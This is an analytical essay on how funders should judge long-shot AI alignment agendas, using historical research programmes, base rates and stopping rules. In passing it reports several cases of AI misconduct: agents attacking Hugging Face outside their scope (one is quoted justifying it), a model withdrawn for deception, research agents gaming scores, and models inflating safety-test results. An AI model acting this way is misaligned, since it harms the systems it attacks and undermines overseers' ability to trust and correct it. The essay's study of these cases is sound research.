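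Other supporters of theoretical work care more about what it produces along the way. They argue that today's experiments often study problems theorists identified years earlier, that mathematicians cost much less than large computing experiments, and that many mathematicians would not be as good at experimental work. On this view, agent foundations could be a sensible investment even if nobody ever completes its theory. But a funder who wants better concepts or tools could pay for those directly, although this would not always have worked, since nobody could have commissioned Gödel's theorems. Many other projects will also probably leave something useful, so that prospect gives a funder little help in choosing among them.

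The third view is that incremental work is preferable. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, used to aim mainly at understanding them fully. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), it now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Recent incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers, have also created a need for people who can find out why a model misbehaved. Such work gets quick feedback, and its value does not depend on a guess about a distant success. Its weakness, as Christiano describes, is that many incremental methods could stop working at about the same level of capability.

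The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks. Christiano himself thinks most alignment research should go into scientific understanding of how models behave, with a little effort for fundamentally new methods, so the dispute is over how much "a little" should be. Incremental research already has far more people, and an extra researcher usually adds more where few others are working. This is a fair argument for giving long shots a somewhat larger share, but it does not show that any particular long shot is a good one.

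### Choosing a class that suits the conclusion

A more basic objection is that people choose whichever reference class supports what they already believe. Christiano compares ARC's task to the history of mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they found in a computation. A sceptic could also reasonably compare it to earlier attempts to understand large neural networks completely, none of which has succeeded.

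The choice of reference class can determine most of the adjusted estimate. Under Kahneman and Tversky's formula, if the correlation ρ between estimates and outcomes is 0.2, Christiano's 10% becomes 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6% when the class average is 2%, and 13.2% when it is 14%.

In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) measured how much the choice of candidates affects the base rate of success in a related problem. Gracia's company has built a tool that tries to spot medical research topics before they take off. A topic counts as a success if its yearly number of papers at least triples within three years and reaches 100. Random draws of 120 entries from all the topics in the data averaged 1.8 successes (1.5%), while random draws of 120 from the tool's own list of candidates averaged 26.7 (22%). The rule for success was the same, so the difference came from the candidates.

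Base rates can still be useful. Gracia proposes settling four things before anyone can know the outcome: the date, the list of candidates, the rule for judging them and the comparison with chance. An alignment funder could do the same by listing every agenda it considered, including those it rejected, and writing down what each would have to achieve in three years. For ARC, a suitable test would be to calculate the accuracy of its 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling can. The funder would then record its forecasts and publish the results whatever they were.

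Such a record would take years to build, and Gracia doesn't have one yet either. The tool's good results so far are for past years whose outcomes were known during its development, and its six sealed forecasts won't be judged until 2029 and 2030. Until alignment has such a record, a funder can at least calculate the expected return under several reference classes and see whether the decision changes. If ARC's work would be worth funding even with a 1% chance of success, the funder doesn't need to settle its reference class first. If it would be worth funding only at 10%, the decision depends mainly on how much the funder trusts Christiano's judgment.

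## How to tell a dead end from slow progress

A funder who can't tell a 1% chance of success from a 10% chance can still limit the loss by stopping a project at a dead end, where more work of the same kind won't achieve its headline goal. Slow progress looks much the same up close, because in both cases the researchers have some results, some failures they can't yet explain, and a plan for next year.

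### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried in the late 1960s to work out when scientists should give up on a theory. He noticed that they often keep one after observations seem to refute it, and that they are often right to. For example, in 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year against those farther away, but nobody detected the shift until 1838. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out that the theory had long counted as established fact by then.

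Lakatos therefore judged whole *research programmes* instead of single theories. A programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. For Newton's followers, the laws of motion and gravity were the core, and the list of known planets was part of the belt. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they assumed an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to the calculated position. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet but never found one. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

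Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, calls a series of theories *progressive* if each version predicts something new and some of the new predictions come true, and *degenerating* otherwise. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and later did the same for Mercury. By Lakatos's standard the first proposal was progressive, because it led to Neptune, and the second was not, but astronomers could not have known in advance which would work.

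ARC's agenda has a hard core too, the belief that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation. Suppose someone wants to estimate what fraction of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A simple estimate assumes that about half do and that the answers for different numbers are independent. Nobody has proved the independence assumption. ARC holds that if it is false, some further argument would correct the estimate. No single failure to find such an argument can refute this belief, because researchers can always conclude that they missed some structure. Under Lakatos's standard, a better test is whether the structure they add also predicts something they did not use to find it. For example, an explanation of one small network might predict the mistakes of another network with the same training.

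Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that the distinction sets no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme. Such a programme may recover, so if it is reasonable to wait one more year, it will be just as reasonable to wait another after that. Lakatos replied that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record, though he thought research foundations should refuse to fund it. Foundations would still have to decide how many bad years count as a poor record.

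### Five signs in the historical cases

The historical projects showed five signs of trouble that a funder could attach dates to. The table lists the years by which an informed observer could have seen each sign.

| Sign | Case | Visible by | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that the goal is impossible | Hilbert's program | 1931 | Most logicians changed their aims within a few years |
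| Forecasts that keep moving | Cyc | 1995 | Lenat moved the project into his own company and continued |
| No outside test | Cyc | 1990 | The team did not replace its original measure of progress |
| Applications chosen by the builders | Fifth Generation | 1992 | MITI gave the software away and paid for two more years |
| A rival that improves faster | Lisp and logic machines | About 1987 | ICOT built special machines until 1992 |

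People acted promptly only on the proof. The other signs are easier to dispute, and most of them are useful only with a measurement.

Nearly every project slips, for instance, so a late forecast means little by itself. A funder can compare how far the completion date has moved with how much time has passed:

slip rate = (new completion date − old completion date) / (years between the two forecasts).

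A project's slip rate is the number of years its expected finish date moves back for each year that passes. At 0 the project is on schedule, and at 1 the goal is as far away as before. In 1990 Lenat's team expected that by 1995 Cyc would learn mainly by reading, and in 2001 he expected it to have learned everything humanity knows by 2011. The date moved back 16 years in 11, a slip rate of about 1.5, although the milestones were slightly different. Kahneman's curriculum team expected to need about two more years and took eight, so its date moved back six years in eight, a rate of 0.75. Any project that eventually finishes has an average slip rate below 1, but its rate may be higher than 1 for a year or two.

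An outside test helps only if the project can fail it, and even then the failure may come from a flaw in the test. Lakatos discusses William Prout's theory that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at about 35.5, which seemed to contradict the theory. His measurement was accurate, but he assumed that carefully purified chlorine was a single substance, when it is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, that no chemist of the time could separate. A method for detecting deceptive AI could similarly fail a test if the models that the testers believed to be deceptive were doing something else.

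When builders choose their own applications, they may avoid the cases their method can't handle without noticing. Shapiro rightly advised letting people who needed an application build it, but he did so in June 1992, when the ten-year project was almost over. Outside users would have helped more around 1988, when ICOT could still have changed its language or dropped its hardware.

Lakatos gave most weight to whether a better rival existed, writing that there must be "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory." This suits a scientist choosing what to believe, because even a faulty theory of gravity is better than none. A funder can give up sooner, because the money can go to a different problem. When a rival does appear, its rate of improvement matters more than its present quality. Ordinary computers were still slower than the PSI-II in 1987 but had caught up by 1990.

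### Proved barriers and believed ones

An impossibility proof is the most reliable of the five signs, but it covers only what it states. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the perceptron, Rosenblatt's simple neural network. The best-known limit concerns a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights *v* and *w*, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold *t*. It cannot learn to output 1 when exactly one input is 1:

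1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output should be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
2. When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so *v* and *w* are each greater than *t*.
3. Then *v* + *w* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*.
4. When both inputs are 1, the unit therefore outputs 1, but it should output 0.

A network with a second layer can easily detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects "at least one input is 1", another detects "both are 1", and a third outputs 1 if only the first condition holds. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they judged that extending the work to more layers would be sterile. They said this judgment was only intuitive and invited others to confirm or reject it. Many readers took it as seriously as the theorems.

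A much more widely accepted barrier in theoretical computer science was recently refuted. 3-SAT asks whether *n* statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition gives a required value, true or false, for up to three of the statements, and it holds if at least one of them has its required value. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Around 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Nobody could prove it, but researchers used it as a standard assumption for more than twenty years. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation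 in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Researchers had used the hypothesis and a stronger version of it to mark other problems as not worth attacking. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a much faster way to count the edits that separate two long texts would refute the stronger version, which looked like a good reason not to search for one. Their theorem is still correct, but the stronger version was refuted along with the original hypothesis, so the theorem is no longer a reason to think a much faster method is impossible.

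A project should therefore record which assumption each barrier depends on. The cryptographers' belief that a program can be scrambled beyond analysis also rests on unproved assumptions. ARC responded by planning to watch networks during training, which avoids the barrier if it exists and has only a small downside if it doesn't.

### False alarms

Relying on the five signs would have ended some projects that deserved to continue. By 1970, a published proof had shown limits of neural networks, a 1958 press forecast about them had failed, and symbolic AI was improving faster. A funder who relied on the signs would have ended the work about 42 years before AlexNet. Machine translation looked at least as bad in 1966. Dostert's deadline had passed, his team had chosen the sentences for its own demonstration, and ALPAC had found human translators better and often cheaper.

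These two alarms were wrong in different ways. In translation, the signs correctly pointed to a failing method, since hand-written rules never could choose between meanings in general text, but they wrongly suggested that the goal was out of reach. Agencies would have done better to close the projects and keep funding research on language and computation, as ALPAC recommended.

Neural networks turned out to be a good method, but a large programme in 1970 would probably still have stalled, because it would have lacked the data and chips that made AlexNet possible. The field needed enough money for a few people to continue, and it got roughly that. If a funder mistakes slow progress for a dead end, cutting the project to a small size does much less harm than ending it.

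LIGO avoided this problem by making an honest forecast. Its planners had said beforehand that a detection would become likely only with the improved detectors, so when the first ones found nothing in eight years, that was no reason to doubt the plan.

How much a sign should change a funder's mind depends on how often it also appears in successful projects. Suppose that it appears in 90% of dead ends and in 40% of projects that eventually succeed. These numbers are invented. If a project began with a 10% chance of success, then after the sign appears its chance is

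(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 4.7%.

The warning sign has roughly halved the chance of success, which may or may not justify stopping. A second sign won't necessarily halve it again, because both may have the same cause. A team without an outside test can easily keep making hopeful forecasts. The historical cases can't supply the real percentages, because they were chosen for having failed.

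### Three decisions to stop or continue

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, gives its managers unusual power to act on early evidence. It agrees on technical milestones with each team and reviews progress regularly, and managers can end a project early or give it more time and money. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, studies how managers use this power and treats it as a form of risk management. An agency can start more doubtful projects if it can stop them after a year. Energy research suits this approach because results such as a battery's capacity are easy to measure. An alignment funder would have to work harder to find equally informative milestones.

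Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped a line of research because of such a measurement. A neural network usually represents a concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that describes this activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept that people could understand. In March 2025 the team reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A *linear probe*, just a weighted sum of the network's internal signals learned from labelled examples, did better than detectors built on the autoencoder's features, including on kinds of request absent from the training data.

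Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the post, "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". Sparse autoencoders had become popular only in late 2023, so the team deprioritised them within about a year and a half. Later in 2025 it also gave up its wider aim of completely reverse-engineering networks, as Nanda explained.

There is a case for persisting with dictionaries of features. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and nobody has labelled examples of a future model secretly planning to escape control. The harmful-intent test favoured probes because such examples were available for it. A dictionary might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Christiano also groups ambitious interpretability with ARC's work as a possible backup if ordinary methods break down, though he thinks ARC is more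 likely to succeed.

DeepMind's evidence is a good reason to spend less on sparse autoencoders. It is a weaker reason to give up on understanding models completely, because that goal may still be achievable with other tools. But people who want to continue should name a task on which their approach ought to beat a probe, such as finding a hidden behaviour that someone else has planted in a model, and set a deadline.

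Christiano has come close to setting a stopping condition for ARC. In August 2026 he wrote that if ARC's bet fails, there is a "significant probability" that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. He did not specify what result would count as failure or promise to stop. An ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, has offered a more definite test. ARC wants simple examples in which it fully understands how a network's structure improves an estimate, and he wrote that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". If ARC combined the researcher's test with Christiano's dates, it would have a stopping condition.

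Passing that test would leave the rest of the agenda untested. ARC also hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet turned this hope into a precise conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. The same researcher expects it will be years before ARC can test its methods for choosing what a model should aim at. ARC could therefore learn in the coming year that its plan fails, but not that the whole plan works.

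### Who can judge

If the signs are ambiguous, a funder might ask experts, or an AI model, which agendas look promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well this works for AI safety proposals. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

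Before any discussion, researchers comparing two proposals agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the judgments they felt strongly confident about matched those of people outside that discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept mainly pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of these pairs, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. The other models were not clearly better than chance. Some changed their answers when the order of the proposals was reversed, and they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question posed.

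Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near it. With so few pairs, a score somewhat under 50% could be bad luck, but general progress in AI has clearly not produced better scores on this test.

The comparison between models and people in *TASTE* is less fair than it looks. A reader pointed out in the online discussion that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the paper's creators agreed that it would be more precise to say models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

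A more serious limit is that *TASTE* measures agreement, and nobody knows which of the proposals would have worked. Experts can agree and be wrong, as they were about Ackermann's proof. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gives models the research literature up to 2025 and checks how closely their proposals match what people published in 2026. The models chose similar topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated them below the published papers, with the largest gap in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This standard also rewards a model for predicting what researchers will do, so a model that scored well in 1970 would have advised against neural networks.

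A funder deciding whether to end a long-shot project should therefore give little weight to a panel's first impressions or a model's initial assessment. Experts are probably more useful earlier, in designing a test that will show whether the agenda works.

### Stopping conditions for an invented agenda

Suppose five researchers want to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is lying, even if training has taught it to hide this. They start in January 2027 with three years of funding. Before they begin, they and their funder agree on the following conditions and name an outside researcher with no stake in the result to apply them.

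| Sign | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Proved impossibility | Someone proves that no practical method can detect lying in the kind of model now in use | Stop, or publish a narrower goal within three months |
| Moving forecasts | The slip rate is 1 or higher at two half-yearly reviews in a row | Halve the budget |
| Outside test | The group classifies fewer than 15 of 20 models correctly in December 2027, and again with 20 new models in March 2028 | Stop |
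| Builders' applications | By June 2028 no AI developer has tried the method on a problem of its own | Spend the remaining money on working with one outside user |
| Faster rival | A linear probe beats the method in both tests, by more the second time | Stop, and publish the comparison |

For the outside test, another group trains the models and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether it will lie about a certain topic. Someone guessing has a 2% chance of passing, which takes at least 15 right out of 20, and a 4% chance of passing at least once in two tests. A method that is right 80% of the time would fail a single test about one time in five, which is too often for one failure to justify ending a project. It would fail both tests only about 4% of the time.

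If someone announces an impossibility proof that relies on an unproved assumption, the group writes the assumption down and continues.

Now suppose the group gets 13 right in December and 16 in March, while the probe gets 14 and 19. The group has passed the outside test on its second attempt, but it still has to stop because the probe was ahead both times and its lead grew from one model to three. With only 20 models in each test, that lead could easily be luck. Under the agreement, one of the five researchers therefore stays on the method for another year, with funds for a third test on 200 models.

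## Where the comparison with alignment research breaks down

Some writers already cite Hilbert's program to warn that alignment may be impossible. Some critics cite Cyc and similar projects to argue that MIRI repeated the mistakes of 1980s AI.

### Hilbert as a warning

The modest version of the warning is that Hilbert's school assumed its problem had a solution, and that alignment researchers do the same. Writers who make this point want a few people to try to prove alignment impossible, and one has suggested spending a few million dollars on the attempt. They tend to describe Gödel as an outsider who set out to refute Hilbert's program. He was in fact trying to advance it, but their advice is still good and would cost little to follow.

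*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. A sufficiently general AI system can carry out any computation, so no procedure can settle every question about its behaviour. Any controller has the same limits, and so does any system that controls the controller. The paper proposes letting AI systems with different goals keep each other in check. In its experiments, chatbots debated ethical questions, and open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. This shows which models are easier to sway, but not that a mixture of misaligned systems would keep people safe.

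The theorems are correct, but they concern all possible AI systems at once. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo et al., 2025) adapts Turing's proof that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will stop. If a program could determine, for every AI model, whether all its outputs would be acceptable, someone could build a model that runs this program on its own code and then does the opposite of what the program predicts.

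The argument relies on a model built to defeat the checking program, so it doesn't rule out a proof that some other model is safe. By the same reasoning, no program can decide whether an arbitrary compiler is correct, yet the CompCert project proved its own compiler correct.

Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems so that a proof is possible. For instance, a developer could run a model that is certain to stop, check its output with a second program, and replace any output that fails the check with a harmless default. The final output then always passes the check, whatever the model does. But the developer still has to write a check that recognizes harm, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Testing every input instead is possible in principle, but there are far too many. An input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more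 than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also relies on Gödel, but acknowledges that an AI could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's theorem to AI and concludes that people who adopt the technology should prepare for its limits. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is the most cautious, calling the comparison only "a historical analogy for orientation".

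The best recent case against the possibility of solving alignment hardly depends on Gödel. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists many proofs that verifying AI systems is hard, but grants that they cover the worst case and do not rule out restricted systems that are easy to verify. It also argues that people disagree about what AI should do, that their values change, that AI may itself change those values, and that systems that are each aligned can do harm together. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will solve alignment once and for all, but not to think that every powerful AI must be unsafe.

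Gödel could refute Hilbert because Hilbert had stated exactly what he wanted to prove. Alignment has no agreed formal statement, so no theorem can refute it as a whole. A theorem could still end a particular agenda, such as ARC's, once ARC has defined "mechanistic". Narrow results can also guide design. Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an AI that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, both with limited computing power or information. They prove that helping the defender with public advice involves an unavoidable tradeoff, which suggests that designers should consider who can see the advice.

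### MIRI and the mistakes of 1980s AI

One critic, who has worked on and off around machine learning since the 1990s, wrote that MIRI's papers reminded him of Cyc. He thought both made the classic mistake of assuming that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible. He argued that anyone who puts a camera on a small robot soon learns otherwise. The camera supplies an array of numbers, from which the robot can at best produce a list of probabilities that the object in front of it is an apple, a can or something else. The calculation in between is a large table of numbers that nobody can read.

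Another reader replied that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years, and that MIRI based its approach on probability instead of hand-written facts. The critic accepted the correction but kept his general impression. He also credited MIRI with proving that several ideas would not work.

The comparison between Cyc and MIRI's research is about half right. Lenat's team tried to write down what a mind knows and failed because there was too much to write. MIRI looked for general principles, whose number need not grow with the number of facts in the world. But both expected people to design an AI's reasoning in terms they understood, and developers train neural networks without designing their reasoning. ARC doesn't assume that people will design it either. It wants computers to find explanations of a network's behavior automatically, and these can be far too long for a person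 to read, provided they give correct estimates.

### Results that arrive too late

Nearly a century passed between Russell's theory of types and the first large computer-checked proofs, and the delay did no harm. But an alignment result may be useless if it comes after people have lost control of powerful AI.

Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that it becomes too late for new results to help, and that a byproduct takes *d* years to become usable. Its expected value is then

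b × (1 − h)^d,

where *b* is the fraction of the risk it removes if it arrives in time. Compare a monitoring tool that removes 1% of the risk with a theory that removes 10%. The tool takes 2 years, and the theory takes 16, the time from the Georgetown demonstration to the Air Force's use of Systran. The other numbers are invented.

| Byproduct | Risk removed if in time | Delay | Expected value, h = 5% | Expected value, h = 20% |
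|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1% | 2 years | 0.90% | 0.64% |
| Theory | 10% | 16 years | 4.4% | 0.28% |
| Theory, faster research | 10% | 4 years | 8.1% | 4.1% |

At the slower pace of research, the theory is worth almost five times as much as the tool when *h* is 5%, and less than half as much when *h* is 20%. The two are worth the same when *h* is about 15%. If superintelligence is the deadline, Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that it arrives within a year puts *h* well above 15%.

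The best reply, shown in the last row, is that the theory would again be the better investment if AI shortened its delay to four years. The logicists had to wait for other people to invent computers, while AI can now do in weeks proof work that used to take experts years. But the same progress could bring the deadline closer, so it helps only if it speeds up safety research by more. Governments might also slow AI down, though Christiano thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

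### Partial success

Simpson showed that finitary reasoning justifies a large part of mathematics, and that result holds whether or not the rest can be justified. Alignment may not divide into independent parts in this way. When a model behaves well on most tasks but misbehaves on others, the same model is doing both, and training may have taught it to look for the exceptions where cheating earns a reward.

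During a test in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The agent understood what people wanted, which is a large part of alignment, but joined the attack anyway. Großmann also warns that rare failures add up. A model that does something harmful once in a million tasks will do so about a thousand times in a billion tasks, and some kinds of harm are unacceptable even once.

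Partial methods, such as incomplete safety tests, can still catch failures before they matter. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. However, a failed test is better evidence than a passed one. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often in such tests, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with such tests.

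Partial success in alignment could also help researchers achieve the rest. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suggests aiming first for AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts. Building such an AI is no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and it may be possible even if people could never align a superintelligence alone. The plan is reasonable as long as the AIs don't sabotage the research. Carlsmith counts such sabotage among the most serious ways the plan could fail.

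Partial alignment is very useful while people can still notice and correct failures, but much less useful once a single failure could remove their ability to do so.

### Testing on real models

MIRI's 2014 agenda was about idealized agents that nobody could build. Researchers can now run experiments on capable models, but agent foundations researchers disagree about whether these experiments help their work.

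Alex_Altair considers agent foundations neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can study any axioms, whether or not these describe anything real. Scientists observe something and look for the laws behind it. Altair wants to understand something real, the behaviour of powerful agents, but he works almost entirely with mathematics and is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He sees no use in experiments on today's models because he thinks those models do not show the behaviour he is studying. He also thinks nobody should build a dangerous agent just to learn from it.

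The anonymous commenter who had objected to Altair's choice of successful fields also objected to this, arguing that humans and current models both act somewhat like agents and that models are easy to test. If a theory predicts nothing about either, the commenter argued, there is little reason to trust it about future AI. Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists can't test because its effects appear only at energies far beyond any experiment. Altair answered that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years he did not have one, and he thought it might take a few more.

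Cole Wyeth, another participant in the discussion, pointed to his earlier prediction that language models would roughly imitate an ideal predictor without being trained to do so. Such a predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. An experiment apparently supported his prediction. He called the evidence very loose, but this is the kind of test the critics were asking for.

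Christiano disagrees with Altair about how different future AI will be. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks Hugging Face to earn a reward and one that would try to take over a government. If he is right, today's models already show the behaviour that matters, and researchers have an advantage that Hilbert's school lacked. If Altair is right, good results on today's models could be misleading. Either way, a theory of agents ought to work on existing agents, so failure on them should count heavily against it and success only moderately in its favour.

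### Byproducts that speed up AI

A good theory of how agents plan could bring a disaster closer by helping a company build an AI that plans better, a risk that logicians working on type theory did not have to worry about. One commenter on agent foundations wrote that he had kept several ideas private for more than a year because of this risk. Supporters of agent foundations reply that its mathematics is among the safety work least likely to make AI more capable.

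Even a small acceleration can outweigh a project's benefit. Suppose the monitoring tool, with *h* at 20%, also brings the deadline forward by one month. Every other safety project then has one month less, and its expected value falls by about 1.8%, because 0.8^(1/12) ≈ 0.982. If the rest of the field would otherwise have removed half the risk, the lost month leaves an extra 0.9% of the risk in place, which is more than the 0.64% the tool was expected to remove.

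Most byproducts of safety research probably bring powerful AI forward by much less than a month, because AI companies have strong reasons to find useful techniques themselves. The exceptions are likely to be methods that improve products, such as the training techniques behind ChatGPT. Researchers can publish tests and impossibility results with little worry, but they should think harder before publishing a method that makes models more capable.

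### When AI does the research

The people in the historical projects did their research themselves, except for Lenat, who used his program Eurisko for some of it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a September 2026 declaration by Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists, says that language models had improved dramatically within a few months and could solve major open problems in many fields.

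AI systems can do some alignment research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude agents ten measurable problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. The agents read earlier work, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared their results. They reduced all ten problems, and the gains carried over to larger models and to tests the agents had not seen.

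For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The comparison favours the agents because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues estimated that running the model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. They caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a lucky score.

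This makes long shots more practical where progress is easy to measure. The agents Chen and colleagues studied had benchmarks to improve on, and they warn that their results may not apply to research without them. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, so alignment could also improve more slowly than capability. Carlsmith likewise expects AI to automate experimental and formal research sooner than conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. ARC is well placed because it can compare its estimates with sampling. Safeguarded AI can check its proofs by computer, though people still have to judge whether the specification is right. Agent foundations benefits least because its main difficulty is finding the right concepts.

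Cheap AI labour also raises the question of why people should work on long shots now, if AI systems might soon redo several years of their work in a week. Christiano answers that if existing alignment methods fail, he expects people to have months or perhaps years to find another approach, while also dealing with many urgent threats. AI will help, but its conceptual work may still be shallow, and people may not understand its solutions in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust them. He also expects future AI systems to resemble today's closely enough that much of the thinking can be done in advance. He isn't dismissing AI labour, since ARC is trying to automate its own research as fast as it can.

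His argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A proof that takes a person a year may soon be worth little, because AI could find it in an afternoon. A precise conjecture or a good test gives AI a target and people a way to check the results. The agents in August depended on benchmarks that people had chosen. Human researchers on a long shot should therefore spend more time on questions and tests and leave more of the proofs to AI.

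### Which lessons survive

Some lessons from the historical projects apply to alignment better than others. From strongest to weakest:

1. State the goal precisely, and agree on a test before starting. This matters even more now, because real models make tests possible and AI researchers need them.
2. Compare any specialized method with how fast general AI is improving. The makers of Lisp machines had to worry about faster computers. Alignment researchers also have to ask whether a general model will soon do their research.
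3. Keep a small effort going when an approach stalls. AI labour makes this cheaper, but neural networks needed more than 40 years to recover from their setback in 1969, and alignment may not have that long.
4. Publish openly. This is still right for tests, failures and impossibility proofs, but a method that could make AI more capable needs a separate decision.
5. Expect byproducts to repay a failed project. This lesson survives worst, because most of the historical byproducts took more than ten years to come into wide use and mainly helped people with other aims. An alignment project should count only byproducts that could reduce the risk within a few years.
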